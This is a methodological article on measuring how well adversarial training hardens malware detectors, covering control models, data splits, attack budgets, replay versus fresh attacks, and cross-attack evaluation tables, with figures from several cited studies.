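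Li and colleagues checked their copy of MalGuise by running it on the common set against MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, at an FPR of 1%. The ASR was over 90%, so the 12.9% against their own undefended detector doesn't mean that the samples were impossible to disguise. However, malware that all nine versions of one detector catch easily may be less obvious to MalConv, so the check doesn't show how much higher the ASR would be on malware outside the common set.

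Using the common set also makes one detector's ASR depend on which others are in the study. Adding a tenth, very poor detector would shrink the set to the most obvious malware and probably lower the ASR of the other nine. For a simple before-and-after comparison, it is better to use only the malware that the undefended detector and one hardened detector both catch. MalGuise (clean) and the undefended detector each caught about 70% of the test malware, so the set they share must contain at least 40% of it, twice the share in the nine-way set. But two hardened detectors that are each compared with the undefended one in this way can't be ranked by their ASRs, because the sets differ.

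A common set leaves out the malware that only one of the detectors catches, which is the malware whose clean verdict changed with hardening. Testers should therefore also attack all the malware that each detector catches and report that ASR beside the common one. The ASR on the common set shows whether the same samples became harder to disguise. The ASR on each detector's own set, together with its clean FNR, gives its FNR under attack for all malware. It also helps to publish four counts: the samples caught by both detectors, by only the undefended one, by only the hardened one, and by neither.

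### A retrained control

Adversarial training usually involves additional training time or data, which could account for part of the improvement. Comparing only the undefended and hardened detectors can't separate this effect from that of the adversarial samples, so developers train a third detector as a control. They retrain the undefended model with as many additional samples and as much computing time as the hardened one received, but use ordinary files instead of adversarial samples. If the attack success rate is 60% for the undefended detector, 52% for the control and 20% for the hardened detector, then the adversarial samples account for 32 of the 40 percentage points of improvement.

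Li and colleagues could easily have added such a control. Their hardened detectors start from the finished undefended model and train further on altered files, but their method also allows the files to stay unaltered. None of their nine configurations trains further on only unaltered files. Further training alone probably wouldn't explain a fall in ASR from 100% to a few percent, as they found for some detectors hardened and attacked with PGD. The control matters more for small changes, such as the fall from 12.9% to 5.1% against MalGuise.

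*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) reports an even smaller change. The hardening was further training on 20, 100 or 250 adversarial samples mixed with benign ones. For a network whose training data was 30% malware, 100 adversarial samples reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, but more samples raised it again, to as much as 79%. When half the training data was malware, only the largest number of samples helped. Changes of six points in either direction could also come from the further training itself, and only a control would show whether they did. The paper nonetheless concludes that simple retraining improves resistance.

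A control would also help to explain improvements on unaltered files. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) tested two kinds of adversarial training and unexpectedly found that both slightly raised accuracy on these files. In the study by Bostani and colleagues, hardening with EvadeDroid raised one Android network's F1 from 88.9% to 90.4%. The models may have learned something useful about malware in general from the altered samples, or they may simply have benefited from more training. If ordinary retraining produces the same improvement, there is no need to run thousands of attacks to get it.

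### Splits by date and by family

A test should also separate the training files from the test files as they would be in actual use. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi randomly divided Android apps from 2011 to 2018 into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so their detector may have trained on malware from 2018 before classifying malware from 2012, which could never happen in practice. Bostani and colleagues keep their apps in chronological order. Li and colleagues always test on the month after the training data, and they also left out June 2024 to create a clear gap between the older and newer data.

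Random splits are a particular problem for measuring hardening because malware comes in families of closely related programs. If altered members of a family are in the training data and other members are in the test set, the hardened detector may recognise the family rather than the alteration. Its ASR would then be low in the test but perhaps much higher for a new family. The undefended detector has also trained on the family, but never on altered members, so a random split can exaggerate the difference between the two detectors' ASRs.

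Splitting by date reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it. In Li and colleagues' data, at least half of each month's families had also appeared the month before. They removed duplicates by comparing file hashes, but changing a single byte changes the hash, so near-copies could remain. To test whether hardening works on unfamiliar malware, testers can keep whole families out of training, or at least report the ASR separately for new and familiar families. Whether the split is by date or by family, an altered file has to stay on the same side as its original.

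Splitting the malware by date estimates how well the detector will do next month, when some malware will be familiar, while splitting by family tests it only on unfamiliar malware. Benign files should also be split by date, since a threshold that gives an FPR of 1% on old software may give a different rate on new software. Li and colleagues couldn't do this because their benign files had no collection dates, so they assumed that benign software stays the same over time. Counting false alarms on recent benign files would test that assumption.

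### One seed or several

Neural network training starts with random parameter values and uses the training files in random order, so the same procedure gives a slightly different detector each time. A program generates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and fixing the seed repeats the same starting values and file order.

Bostani and colleagues argue for fixed seeds in large studies. They acknowledge that averaging the results of repeated runs reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove it and quickly becomes impractical. Their study trained more than 1,000 models, at 4 to 140 hours each, and took over six months. Running everything five times would have taken more than two and a half years. With fixed seeds and identical hardware and software, other researchers can reproduce each result exactly, and any difference between two models must come from the setting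 that changed.

A reproducible result may still be unusual, which weakens this argument. After the first few training steps, two models with different settings have different parameters, so using the same seed no longer means that chance affects them equally. Bostani and colleagues hardened a decision tree with PGD and measured its robust accuracy against PK-Greedy. It was 58.1% when the training attack could change up to 50 features, 18.8% at 55 features, and 49.2% at 60. The low result at 55 seems more likely to come from one bad training run than from anything peculiar about that limit, but only more runs could settle it.

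A before-and-after comparison involves only two or three models, so repeated runs are usually practical. In the study by Li and colleagues, the undefended detector took 0.24 hours per test month and MalGuise (clean) took 0.76, including the attacks needed to prepare its training samples. Five runs of both would take about five hours per test month. MalGuise (adv) took 18.4 hours, so five runs would take almost four days. The study's reported standard deviations describe variation between test months, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the same detector were trained again on the same data.

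Each run needs its own calibration because each new model produces different scores. Developers also need one rule for choosing which saved version of a network to keep from training. Al-Dujaili and colleagues kept the version with the lowest loss on validation data. *Where the Numbers Come From* found that this choice alone can change the apparent gap between two models. Comparing the best version of the hardened detector with the last version of the undefended one would therefore bias the result.

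## The attack budget

An ASR also depends on the attack budget, which is the set of limits on the attacker, such as how much of the file they may change and how many times they may try. For almost any detector, the ASR will range from low when the attacker may change one byte and try once to high when they may rewrite most of the file and try a million times. A before-and-after comparison has to state the budget, because the same hardening can look like a large gain under one budget and almost no gain under another.

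*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences of all kinds, asks anyone who proposes a defence to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Otherwise, it argues, a claim that the defence works is often either impossible or trivial to disprove. The attacker's goal against a malware detector is always evasion, so the budget covers only knowledge and capabilities.

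### The limits and their units

Studies of malware detectors limit the attacker in several ways:

- The number of features changed. For yes/no features this is the Hamming distance, the number of places where two lists differ. An attack that switches two features on and one off has a Hamming distance of 3.
- The size of the change to each feature, usually written ε or δ, for features that can take many values. Li and colleagues convert programs to images and let PGD move each input value by at most 2/255 or 8/255 of the range from black to white.
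- The number of bytes changed or added.
- The growth of the file, as a percentage of its original size. Li and colleagues let MalGuise add at most 5%, which is 50,000 bytes for a program of one megabyte.
- The number of queries, meaning how often the attacker submits a file to the detector and sees the result.
- The number of search steps, such as the rounds of PGD.
- Knowledge of the model. This has no unit, so testers have to say whether the attacker knows the parameters, sees only the score or sees only the verdict.

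Describing most attacks takes several of these limits. In the study by Li and colleagues, the MalGuise attacker sees only the score, may enlarge the file by up to 5%, and searches in six rounds of 40 trials, which allows about 240 queries per file.

Limits in different units are hard to compare, and even a byte count can be misleading. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attack Magika, a neural network that Google built to identify file types. Magika takes only 1,536 bytes of each file as input, 512 from each of the beginning, middle and end. Changing three of those bytes alters 0.2% of the model's input, but a far smaller fraction of a file of several megabytes.

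The attacker also doesn't need to keep the number of changes small, because the malware only has to keep working. In research on images, the changes have to be small because a person would notice large ones, but nobody inspects a program's bytes in this way. Nasr and colleagues point out that changing 100 bytes isn't necessarily more obvious than changing 10. They still count bytes because the count indicates how difficult a model is to fool and lets them compare defences.

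### Permitted changes and search effort

Limits on features, bytes and file growth determine which altered versions of a program the attacker may use, while limits on queries and search steps determine how thoroughly the attacker can search them. Suppose a piece of malware has 1,000 permitted versions and only one evades the detector. An attacker who tries 100 at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and one who tries all 1,000 is certain to, though the detector is equally vulnerable in both cases. A measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on the share of malware that has a permitted evading version, because the attack may have missed some.

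Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, varied the two kinds of limit separately. They trained an ordinary neural network on 2,381 numerical features of Windows programs and attacked it with full knowledge of the model. The attack resembles PGD, and a limit of 0.1 lets it move each feature by a tenth of that feature's standard deviation. With 100 search steps, the results were:

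| Largest change per feature | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.10% |
| 0.01 | 3.50% |
| 0.02 | 5.24% |
| 0.05 | 22.37% |
| 0.1 | 72.04% |

Either 3% or 72% would be an accurate ASR for this network. Even the 3% may be mostly malware that the network already missed before the attack, because Acharya and Zhang count all malware that it classifies as benign afterward.

They then held the limit at 0.1 and the step size at 0.005, and varied the number of steps. The ASR was 21.71% with 10 steps, 71.76% with 50, and 72.04% with both 100 and 200. Ten steps of 0.005 move a feature by at most 0.05, so the 10-step attack couldn't have used its whole budget. Its ASR is close to the 22.37% in the table for a limit of 0.05. A tester who reported only the 10-step result would understate the ASR at a limit of 0.1 by about 50 percentage points.

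An attack may also make changes well below the permitted limit for other reasons. Acharya and Zhang wanted to evade the network without noticeably shifting its scores, which operators sometimes monitor, so one version of their attack penalized the overall distance between the original and altered features. With a limit of 0.1 and 100 steps, its ASR was only 3.09%. Testers should report the size of the changes an attack actually made as well as the limit.

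To check whether an attack has searched enough, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the ASR rises. In Acharya and Zhang's test, going from 50 steps to 100 added 0.28 points, and going from 100 to 200 added nothing. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a study of image classifiers, plots one curve of attack success against the size of the change and another against the number of steps or queries.

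Running more steps doesn't help much if the search method suits the problem poorly. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked PAD-SMA, the adversarially trained Android detector with a second detector for altered files, using several white-box methods that each had 10,000 steps and could change any number of features. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack succeeded on 36.82% of samples, a version of PGD on 79.90%, and their own attack, σ-binary, on 94.56%. CW tends to make many small fractional changes, which are often lost when the tester rounds each feature to 0 or 1. With a cruder rounding method, CW succeeded on only 8.25%.

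A white-box before-and-after test should permit the same changes to the malware for both detectors and continue the search on each until extra steps stop helping. Using the same number of steps for both can exaggerate the gain if the hardened detector takes longer to attack. Suppose that 50 steps give an attack success rate of 90% for the undefended detector and 20% for the hardened one, while 500 steps give 91% and 45%. At 50 steps, hardening appears to prevent 78% of the successful attacks, but at 500 steps it prevents only about half.

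Queries are different because they can expose a black-box attacker. If a detector runs as an online service, its operator may notice thousands of similar files from one source, so it makes sense to allow the same number of queries against the original and hardened detectors.

Computing time is a weaker reason to stop a search early. Li and colleagues argue that a much longer MalGuise search would be impractical for a real attacker. They spent 17.66 hours attacking about 3,060 older malware samples with 30 workers. If they attacked every sample at all three thresholds, each search took one worker about three and a half minutes on average. Those minutes add up for a tester with thousands of files, but an attacker with one program to disguise could search for much longer.

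### The curve of attack success against budget

Testing a detector at many budgets produces a curve, with the budget on the horizontal axis and the ASR on the vertical axis. For each of N attacked samples, let $d_i$ be the smallest change with which the attack evades the detector, or infinity if it never does. The ASR at budget k is then:

$$\text{ASR}(k) = \frac{\#\{i : d_i \le k\}}{N}$$

Suppose four malware samples evade a detector after 2, 4, 9 and 30 feature changes, and a fifth never does. The ASR is 40% at a budget of 5 changes, 60% at 10, and 80% at 50 or with no limit. The ASR can't fall as the budget grows, because an attacker who may make 50 changes can always stop at 10.

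*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends basing evaluations on the equivalent curve for robust accuracy, and computes it with attacks that search for the smallest successful change. One such search per sample gives the whole curve, while PGD has to run again for every budget. Either way, the curve is an estimate. If the attack finds an evasion that takes nine changes but misses one that takes six, the measured ASR at budgets of six to eight is too low.

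The median change summarises the curve in one number. In the example it is 9 if the sample that never evades the detector counts as needing more changes than the others. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi take the median over successful attacks only, which here gives 6.5. Their version should always appear with the ASR because it can mislead on its own. If hardening stopped every attack except those that need two changes, the median would be 2, which would make the detector look very weak.

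The right-hand end of the curve shows the ASR with no limit on the number of changes. An attacker who could change every feature could copy all the features of a benign program that the detector accepts, so the true ASR would be 100%. A lower ASR means either that the attacker isn't allowed to change some features or that the search failed, so it's weak evidence of robustness.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured such curves with σ-binary on 3,104 Android malware samples, each with 10,000 yes/no features. The attacker knew everything about each detector, including any second detector. PAD-SMA ran in conservative mode, which labels suspicious files as malware.

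| Detector | ASR, 10 changes | ASR, 50 changes | ASR, no limit | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 |

The size of the improvement depends almost entirely on the budget. AT-MaxMA, which uses adversarial training with a mixture of attacks, lowers the ASR by 71 points when the attacker is allowed 10 changes, 35 points at 50 and only 3 points with no limit. A reader who saw only one of these figures would judge the hardening very differently depending on which one it was.

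The ranking of the detectors also changes with the budget. AT-MaxMA has a lower ASR than PAD-SMA at 10 and 50 changes but a higher one with no limit, because its ASR keeps rising after 50 changes while PAD-SMA's stays nearly flat. A developer of either detector could therefore choose a budget at which their own has the lower ASR.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi describe this as a trade-off between resistance to small and to large changes. The evidence favours AT-MaxMA more strongly than that suggests. It leads by 13 points at 10 changes and by almost 25 at 50, while PAD-SMA's lead with no limit is about 2 points, or 64 samples out of 3,104. With no limit, both detectors fail almost every time, and a better search might close the gap. AT-MaxMA also has a slightly lower FPR than PAD-SMA, so its lead doesn't come from flagging files more readily, although that may explain part of the improvement over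 the plain network.

Curves for different detectors can also start from different points. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that a curve of robust accuracy begins at the model's clean accuracy, so comparing the areas under two such curves is unfair if the models' clean accuracies differ. An ASR curve that counts only malware the detector caught before the attack always starts at zero, but it leaves out the samples the detector already missed. Putting ASR(k) into the formula for the FNR under attack gives a curve that includes them. Including them makes little difference for the four Android detectors, which miss at most about 2% of unaltered malware, but much more for the Windows detectors of Li and colleagues, which miss about 30% or more.

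### Attacks larger than those in training

Adversarial training uses its own attack budget, which a real attacker has no reason to stay within. Li and colleagues tested this by training detectors with PGD at one size of change and attacking them at another. They trained with five search steps, each long enough for the attack to reach its limit, and tested with 20 steps. The undefended detector had an ASR of 100% at both sizes.

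Li and colleagues trained DART (adv), which uses PGD to increase the classification error on the older files, with ε = 2/255. Its ASR was 3.2% when they attacked it with the same ε and 75.9% when they attacked it with ε = 8/255. The ASR of DART (clean), which leaves the older files unaltered, rose from 28.6% to 99.9%, in practice no better than having no defence. Both attacks used 20 steps, so the increases came from the larger changes that ε = 8/255 allows.

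Li and colleagues call this "robustness overfitting", meaning that the model learned to resist changes up to a certain size but had little resistance to larger ones. Training with larger changes helped. DART (adv) trained with ε = 8/255 had an ASR of 12.1% against attacks of that size.

The larger training budget also lowered the clean TPR from 66.6% to 57.5%, so it isn't better in every case. Under the larger attack, the formula gives an FNR of about 84% for the detector trained with small changes and about 49% for the one trained with large changes. Under the smaller attack, the detector trained with small changes would miss about 36% of the malware. The one trained with large changes would miss at least 42.5%, its clean FNR, even if no attack succeeded. These FNRs are as approximate as the earlier ones, but they show that a detector trained with a larger budget can miss more malware if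 attackers make only small changes.

The study of Magika found a similar limit with changes to actual bytes. Gmail uses Magika to choose which specialised malware scanner examines an attachment, so a wrong file type can send malware to a scanner that isn't built to recognise it. An attack in this study succeeds when Magika gets the file type wrong, which doesn't necessarily mean that malware escapes detection. Nasr and colleagues tested ten files of each of 113 types. With full knowledge of the model, they could fool it on about 90% of files by changing five bytes, if the files didn't have to keep working.

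They then trained a private version of Magika on unaltered files and files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes, which they made by attacking the public version. They tested the private version with changes designed to fool similar models. Training with more altered bytes made it resist larger changes, but the attack success rate rose to nearly 100% once the attacker altered more bytes than the training limit.

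Raising the training budget quickly reduced accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% without adversarial training to 97% after training with 10 altered bytes and below 90% with 15. Nasr and colleagues gave up on adversarial training and worked with Google to deploy a defence in Gmail that scrambles the input with a secret key. An attacker with large computing resources but no access to the key had to alter 50 bytes to reach a 20% success rate.

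Adversarial training may have been weak here partly because the training attack always targeted the public model. The private model therefore never trained on changes aimed at its own current weaknesses. Still, Li and colleagues found a similar sharp rise in attack success just above the training budget, even though they attacked the current model at every step.

### Choosing the budgets

Testers should attack both detectors at three or more budgets: the one used in training, a larger one, and the largest that a real attacker could use. They should choose these budgets before seeing the results, since the Android curves show how easily a later choice could favour one detector.

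Measuring the ASR at the training budget tests whether hardening achieved its immediate aim. If the ASR is still high at that budget, the training itself probably needs work. Carlini and colleagues note that an attack above a defence's stated limit doesn't disprove its developers' claim. A detector described as resistant to five changed bytes may be resistant to five even if six defeat it, but someone deciding whether to use the detector still needs to know that six changed bytes defeat it.

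Testing above the training budget shows whether protection declines gradually or collapses. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) offers a way to space these tests for image classifiers. It starts with about the largest change that an adversarially trained model can withstand with almost no loss of accuracy. It then doubles the size until the change either cuts that model's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. Doubling works for malware as well. If a detector was trained against up to 10 feature changes, a tester could allow 10, 20, 40 and then 80.

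The upper limit of the budget needs a different rule for malware, because a file doesn't have to look right to a person. The limit depends on how much of the program can change without breaking it, how large the file can become and how many queries the detector's operator would tolerate. Nasr and colleagues report for Magika that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes within the first 2,048. Training on 5 to 15 altered bytes covers only a small part of what an attacker could change.

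For a detector that uses yes/no features, testers can estimate the upper end of the budget by running an attack that edits real programs, with no limit on feature changes, and counting how many features change. If nine in ten of the working samples differ from their originals in at most 120 features, 120 is a reasonable largest budget for the faster feature-space attacks. An ASR measured without a limit is still useful for checking the attack, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between detectors.

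## Old adversarial samples and fresh attacks

Studies use "ASR after hardening" for the results of two different tests. In a replay, testers keep the adversarial samples they made against the undefended detector and count how many also evade the hardened one. In a fresh attack, they start again from the original malware and run the attack against the hardened detector. A replay takes much less work, but it can make hardening look far more effective than it is, because a real attacker can run the attack again.

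### A moved boundary

Suppose an attack adds harmless functions to a program one at a time, stops as soon as the detector calls the program benign, and may add at most ten. For one piece of malware, the verdicts are:

| Functions added | 0 to 4 | 5 to 7 | 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | malware | benign | benign |
| Hardened detector | malware | malware | benign |

The attack stops after adding five functions to a malware program, because that is enough to evade the undefended detector. Hardening raises the number needed to eight, so the hardened detector catches the old sample. If all the test malware behaves this way, replaying the old samples against the hardened detector gives an ASR of 0%, but a fresh attack adds eight functions to each program and has an ASR of 100%.

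The hardening helped, because the attacker now needs three more functions and would fail with a budget of seven. But replaying the old samples would give the same result for a detector that no number of added functions could fool. Attacks that stop at the first success, as MalGuise does, tend to produce samples just past the old boundary, so a small shift in the boundary is enough to catch them.

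A replay also starts from samples chosen because they evaded the undefended detector, so the ASR before hardening is 100% by construction. Almost any other model would catch some of them, hardened or not. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect with image classifiers. One ordinary classifier got 69.6% of images wrong when the attack targeted it, but only 43.8% when the attack targeted a different ordinary classifier. Evaluators should therefore also test a retrained control on the old samples, to show how many any new model would catch.

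Some studies test the original and hardened detectors on adversarial samples made to evade a different detector. Lobascio, Andresini and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training to Improve Accuracy and Robustness*, hardened a neural network for detecting Windows malware with FGSM, the one-step relative of PGD. They then tested both versions on malware that a team including two of them had altered to evade MalConv in an earlier study. On a mixture of ordinary malware and samples from GAMMA, a black-box attack that inserts benign content, the TPR rose from 88.5% to 91.6%. Lobascio and colleagues treat such increases as a gain in robustness.

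On ordinary malware alone, however, the TPR rose by more, from 84.2% to 88.5%. With the 13,541 ordinary and 6,857 GAMMA samples that the study lists, these rates imply that the undefended network already detected about 97% of the GAMMA samples and the hardened one about 98%. Both shares are approximate, because the published precision falls, which adding only malware to the test couldn't cause. Even so, almost all the improvement seems to have come from ordinary malware. The test gives little evidence of how either network would perform against an attacker who targeted it.

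### Attacks that have to learn again

Some attacks train a model to evade a particular detector. Running that model on new malware isn't a fresh attack, because the model learned to evade the old detector. *How to Train your Antivirus* deals with such an attack. The detector is part of a commercial antivirus product and reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. The report lists details such as the files, registry keys and commands the program used.

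The attacker is a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error which changes to the report lower the malware score. It can make only changes that the developers consider possible without breaking the malware. The limit is 1,000 or 2,000 changes, which is generous for reports that average about 1,000 entries. The data came from 26,200 Windows programs, including 17,600 malware samples from three families.

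Hardening took 15 rounds. In each round, a new agent trained from scratch against the current detector and produced altered reports. The developers then trained the detector for one pass on a mix of original and altered reports. They used new agents because those from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector. A new agent could still succeed with the same permitted changes by learning to combine them differently.

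Two of the four main results that the study tracked over the rounds suggested very different levels of resistance to attack. The detector's accuracy on held-out adversarial reports from the same agent that had supplied the training samples stayed near 100% throughout. However, the ASR of each round's new agent started high and took several rounds to fall to about 0%, which the study shows as a curve without figures for each round. A developer who looked only at the held-out samples might have stopped after the first round, when a new agent could still evade the detector.

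*How to Train your Antivirus* therefore warns that accuracy on held-out samples from the same agent isn't a true sign of robustness. Its final test is a longer attack on reports that neither the detector nor the agent had seen, using only malware that the detector classified correctly. For the version of the detector that separates malware from benign programs, the results were:

| Hardening | ASR, 1,000 changes | ASR, 2,000 changes |
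|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| 15 rounds with agents | 0.0% | 1.6% |

A second version, which also identifies the malware family, went from an ASR of about 100% to 0.0% and 0.5%. The study describes the ASR as consistently falling to 0, which slightly overstates its results with 2,000 changes. It also uses "robust accuracy" both for accuracy on held-out samples during the rounds and, in its final results, for what is essentially 1 minus the ASR. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from a weaker test.

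These results are much better evidence than a replay, but an ASR near zero can also mean that the agent failed to learn. During the rounds, each agent attacking the first version trained for 50,000 to 300,000 steps. A failed attempt uses 1,000 or 2,000 steps, so an agent facing a strong detector could have had as few as 25 attempts to learn from. The final attack was more extensive, but it would also be useful to keep increasing the agent's training until the ASR stops rising.

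### Shared ingredients

Even a fresh attack can make a detector look stronger than it is if the test samples are built from the same material as the training samples. Many attacks on real programs insert content copied from benign ones, such as a block of bytes or a piece of app code. Suppose an attack always copies from the same 20 programs, and developers harden the detector on thousands of malware samples that contain pieces of those programs. The detector learns to flag the pieces, so it catches new malware altered with them, but an attacker who copies from a different program may still evade it.

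Adversarial training on malware makes this shortcut easy to learn. Developers normally alter only malware, so training samples that contain traces of the attack are almost always labelled "malware". The detector can lower its training loss by recognising those traces, without learning anything more about the malicious code.

Two of the five attack tools that Košťál and Jureček used to build their Windows dataset, GAMMA and MalwareTotal, inserted content from a few applications on PortableApps.com and from the Chromium browser. These tools produced 43% of the published samples sorted by family and 60% of those sorted by type. Košťál and Jureček split the samples into training and test sets after generating them, so pieces of the same benign program could end up in both. Some of the improvement they found after adding correctly labelled samples may come from recognising those pieces. The same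 overlap may exist in *How to Train your Antivirus*, where the agents take new entries from benign reports and the study does not describe a separate set of reports for the final attack.

Testers can prevent the overlap by dividing the ingredients before they run any attack:

1. Divide the original malware into training and test groups, by date or by family.
2. Divide the benign programs that the attack copies from into a training pool and a test pool. Keep all versions of a product in the same pool, along with other programs built from the same code.
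3. Keep both pools out of the detectors' ordinary training data.
4. Harden the detector with samples that use only the training pool.
5. Attack the test malware afresh against both detectors, once with each pool.

The results might look like this invented example:

| | ASR, training pool | ASR, test pool |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 60% | 50% |
| Hardened detector | 5% | 35% |

Hardening lowers the ASR by 55 percentage points when attacks use benign programs from the training pool, but by only 15 when they use new ones. The 15-point drop is the better estimate of the benefit of hardening, because an attacker can choose from far more benign programs than the developers used. The undefended detector should also be tested with both pools, because one may produce more successful attacks than the other, as the training pool does here.

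Another check is to insert the same content into benign files. If the hardened detector flags 1% of ordinary benign files but 70% of those with inserted content, it is reacting to the content or to the way the attack inserts it. Testing with separate pools of content shows only whether the detector has learned the content. If it has learned the insertion method, it will also catch samples made from new content, so only a different attack will expose the weakness.

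### Training that weakens the attack

Research on images found a related problem even with newly generated adversarial samples. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) hardened an image classifier with one-step attacks, which calculate the gradient once and make a single large change. At the largest change they tested, the ordinary classifier was 29.5% accurate under this attack and the hardened one was 73.9% accurate, close to its 77.6% on unaltered images. An iterative version of the attack, which takes many small steps, reduced their accuracy to 0.7% and 1.5% respectively. A test using only the training attack would have missed that hardening gave almost no protection against the iterative version.

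When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a classifier with FGSM, it classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. FGSM uses the correct label to choose its change, and they concluded that the change was so simple and predictable that the classifier could infer the label from it. They called this "label leaking" and found that it disappeared with attacks that didn't use the correct label. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found the effect even without the correct label, and argues that it is a natural result of training on one-step samples.

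Tramèr and colleagues showed that the training had also weakened the attack. They tested the hardened classifier of Kurakin and colleagues, which got 22.0% of unaltered images wrong. Its error rates on attacked images were:

| Attack on the hardened classifier | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Fresh one-step attack | 26.6% |
| One-step samples made against the undefended classifier | 35.6% |
| Fresh one-step attack after a small random change | 64.8% |

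Very close to each image, the gradient had become a poor guide to which changes would cause an error. This is called gradient masking. A small random change moved the attack out of this area, and the gradient became useful again. Samples made against the hardened classifier were also less effective against other classifiers. One undefended classifier got 31.1% of them wrong, compared with 39.2% of the samples made against the original. This suggests that hardening had made the attack produce weaker samples, and had not only made the classifier better at resisting strong ones.

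Here the replay was a stronger test than the fresh attack, whereas the fresh attack was stronger when the boundary had moved. Testers can guard against both problems by counting a malware sample as evading the hardened detector if either its old or its fresh version does. For example, if 12 of 100 samples evade the detector with their old version and 8 with their fresh version, including 3 that evade it with both, the ASR is 17%, provided that both versions stay within the same budget.

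Tramèr and colleagues proposed training partly on samples made against other, fixed models, because the model in training can't weaken those samples. Under a fresh one-step attack of the kind used in training, one classifier hardened this way had an error rate of 43.3%, compared with 26.6% for the earlier hardened classifier. But under the most damaging of several attacks transferred from models not used in training, the new classifier's error rate was 33.4%, compared with 40.8% for the earlier one. Testing only with the fresh training attack would therefore have wrongly ranked the earlier classifier as more resistant to an attacker without access to the model. The new classifier still had little resistance to stronger white-box attacks.

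Later work tried to keep one-step training because it requires less computation. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, added terms to the training objective to counter gradient masking. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) attributes the masking to overfitting on one-step samples and counters it with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both papers report results comparable to those of multi-step training, which requires more computation. A malware detector hardened with a one-step attack still needs testing against an attack that uses many steps and random starting points, whichever remedy its developers used.

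### Where replay is useful

A replay is the right test for whether a detector now catches known evasive samples. Some attackers will keep sending the same altered files after a vendor updates its product. The vendor can store these files and run them through every new version, which also shows whether an update has undone an earlier improvement. This takes only as long as scanning the files.

Replay can also spare testers an unnecessary, resource-intensive attack. If 40% of the old samples evade the hardened detector within the permitted budget, the hardening has already failed on those samples, and a fresh attack can only find more failures. If the replay rate is low, testers have reason to run the fresh attack.

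Testers who replay old adversarial samples should state which detector and threshold the samples were made against, and whether any were used in hardening. A detector that catches samples it trained on may only have memorised them, so the replay should also include altered versions of malware that was kept out of training. Testers should label the result as a replay rather than as the hardened detector's attack success rate.

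## Attacks not used in training

Even an attack run afresh on the hardened detector may use the same method that the developers used to harden it. The ASR then covers only attackers who use that method, but real attackers can choose others. A test therefore also needs held-out attacks, meaning attacks not used in the hardening.

### The cross-attack table

The results fit in a table with one row for each detector and one column for each test attack. In this invented example, developers harden three copies of a detector, each with a different attack:

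| | ASR, attack A | ASR, attack B | ASR, attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Trained on A | 5% | 60% | 65% |
| Trained on B | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Trained on C | 85% | 40% | 8% |

The figures on the diagonal, from 5% to 8%, show how well each hardened detector resists the attack it was trained on. They are the lowest success rates in the table, and the only ones reported by a study that tests only with the training attack. The detector trained on attack A has the lowest rate on the diagonal, but it is hardly better than the undefended detector against attack C, and attack B still succeeds on most samples. The detector trained on attack B has the highest rate on the diagonal, but it resists attacks not used in its training better than the other two hardened detectors do.

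Attacks differ in strength, so a low ASR may mean only that the attack was weak from the start. The table needs the undefended row so that readers can compare each ASR with the undefended detector's in the same column.

### The per-sample worst case

An attacker who has several attacks needs only one of them to work. The per-sample worst case takes this into account by counting a sample as evaded if any of the test attacks succeeds on it. With N samples and a set T of test attacks, it is:

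$$\text{ASR}_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{a\in T}\,s_{i,a}$$

Here $s_{i,a}$ is 1 if attack a succeeds on sample i and 0 if it fails.

Suppose the row for the detector trained on attack B comes from tests on 100 samples. Attack A succeeds on 50 of them. Attack B succeeds on 10, including 4 on which A failed, and attack C succeeds on 20, including 11 on which both A and B failed. At least one attack succeeds on 50 + 4 + 11 = 65 samples, so the worst-case ASR is 65%, while the average of the three ASRs is 27% and the highest is 50%.

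The worst case is at least as high as the highest single ASR, which is 50% here, because every success of the strongest attack counts towards it. The two are equal only if the other attacks succeed on no sample that the strongest one missed. The worst case is at most the sum of the ASRs, which is 80% here. The separate ASRs don't determine where it lies between these limits, so testers have to record the outcome of every attack on every sample.

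Adding an attack to the set can raise the worst-case attack success rate but never lower it. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to use the same set of attacks on both detectors.

### Partial protection on Windows

In 2018, Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested each of their hardened networks against the attacks used to train the others. Nearly every network resisted the attack it was trained on but did poorly against at least one other. All the attacks edited the same yes/no features, so changing only how an attack searched for edits could defeat the hardening.

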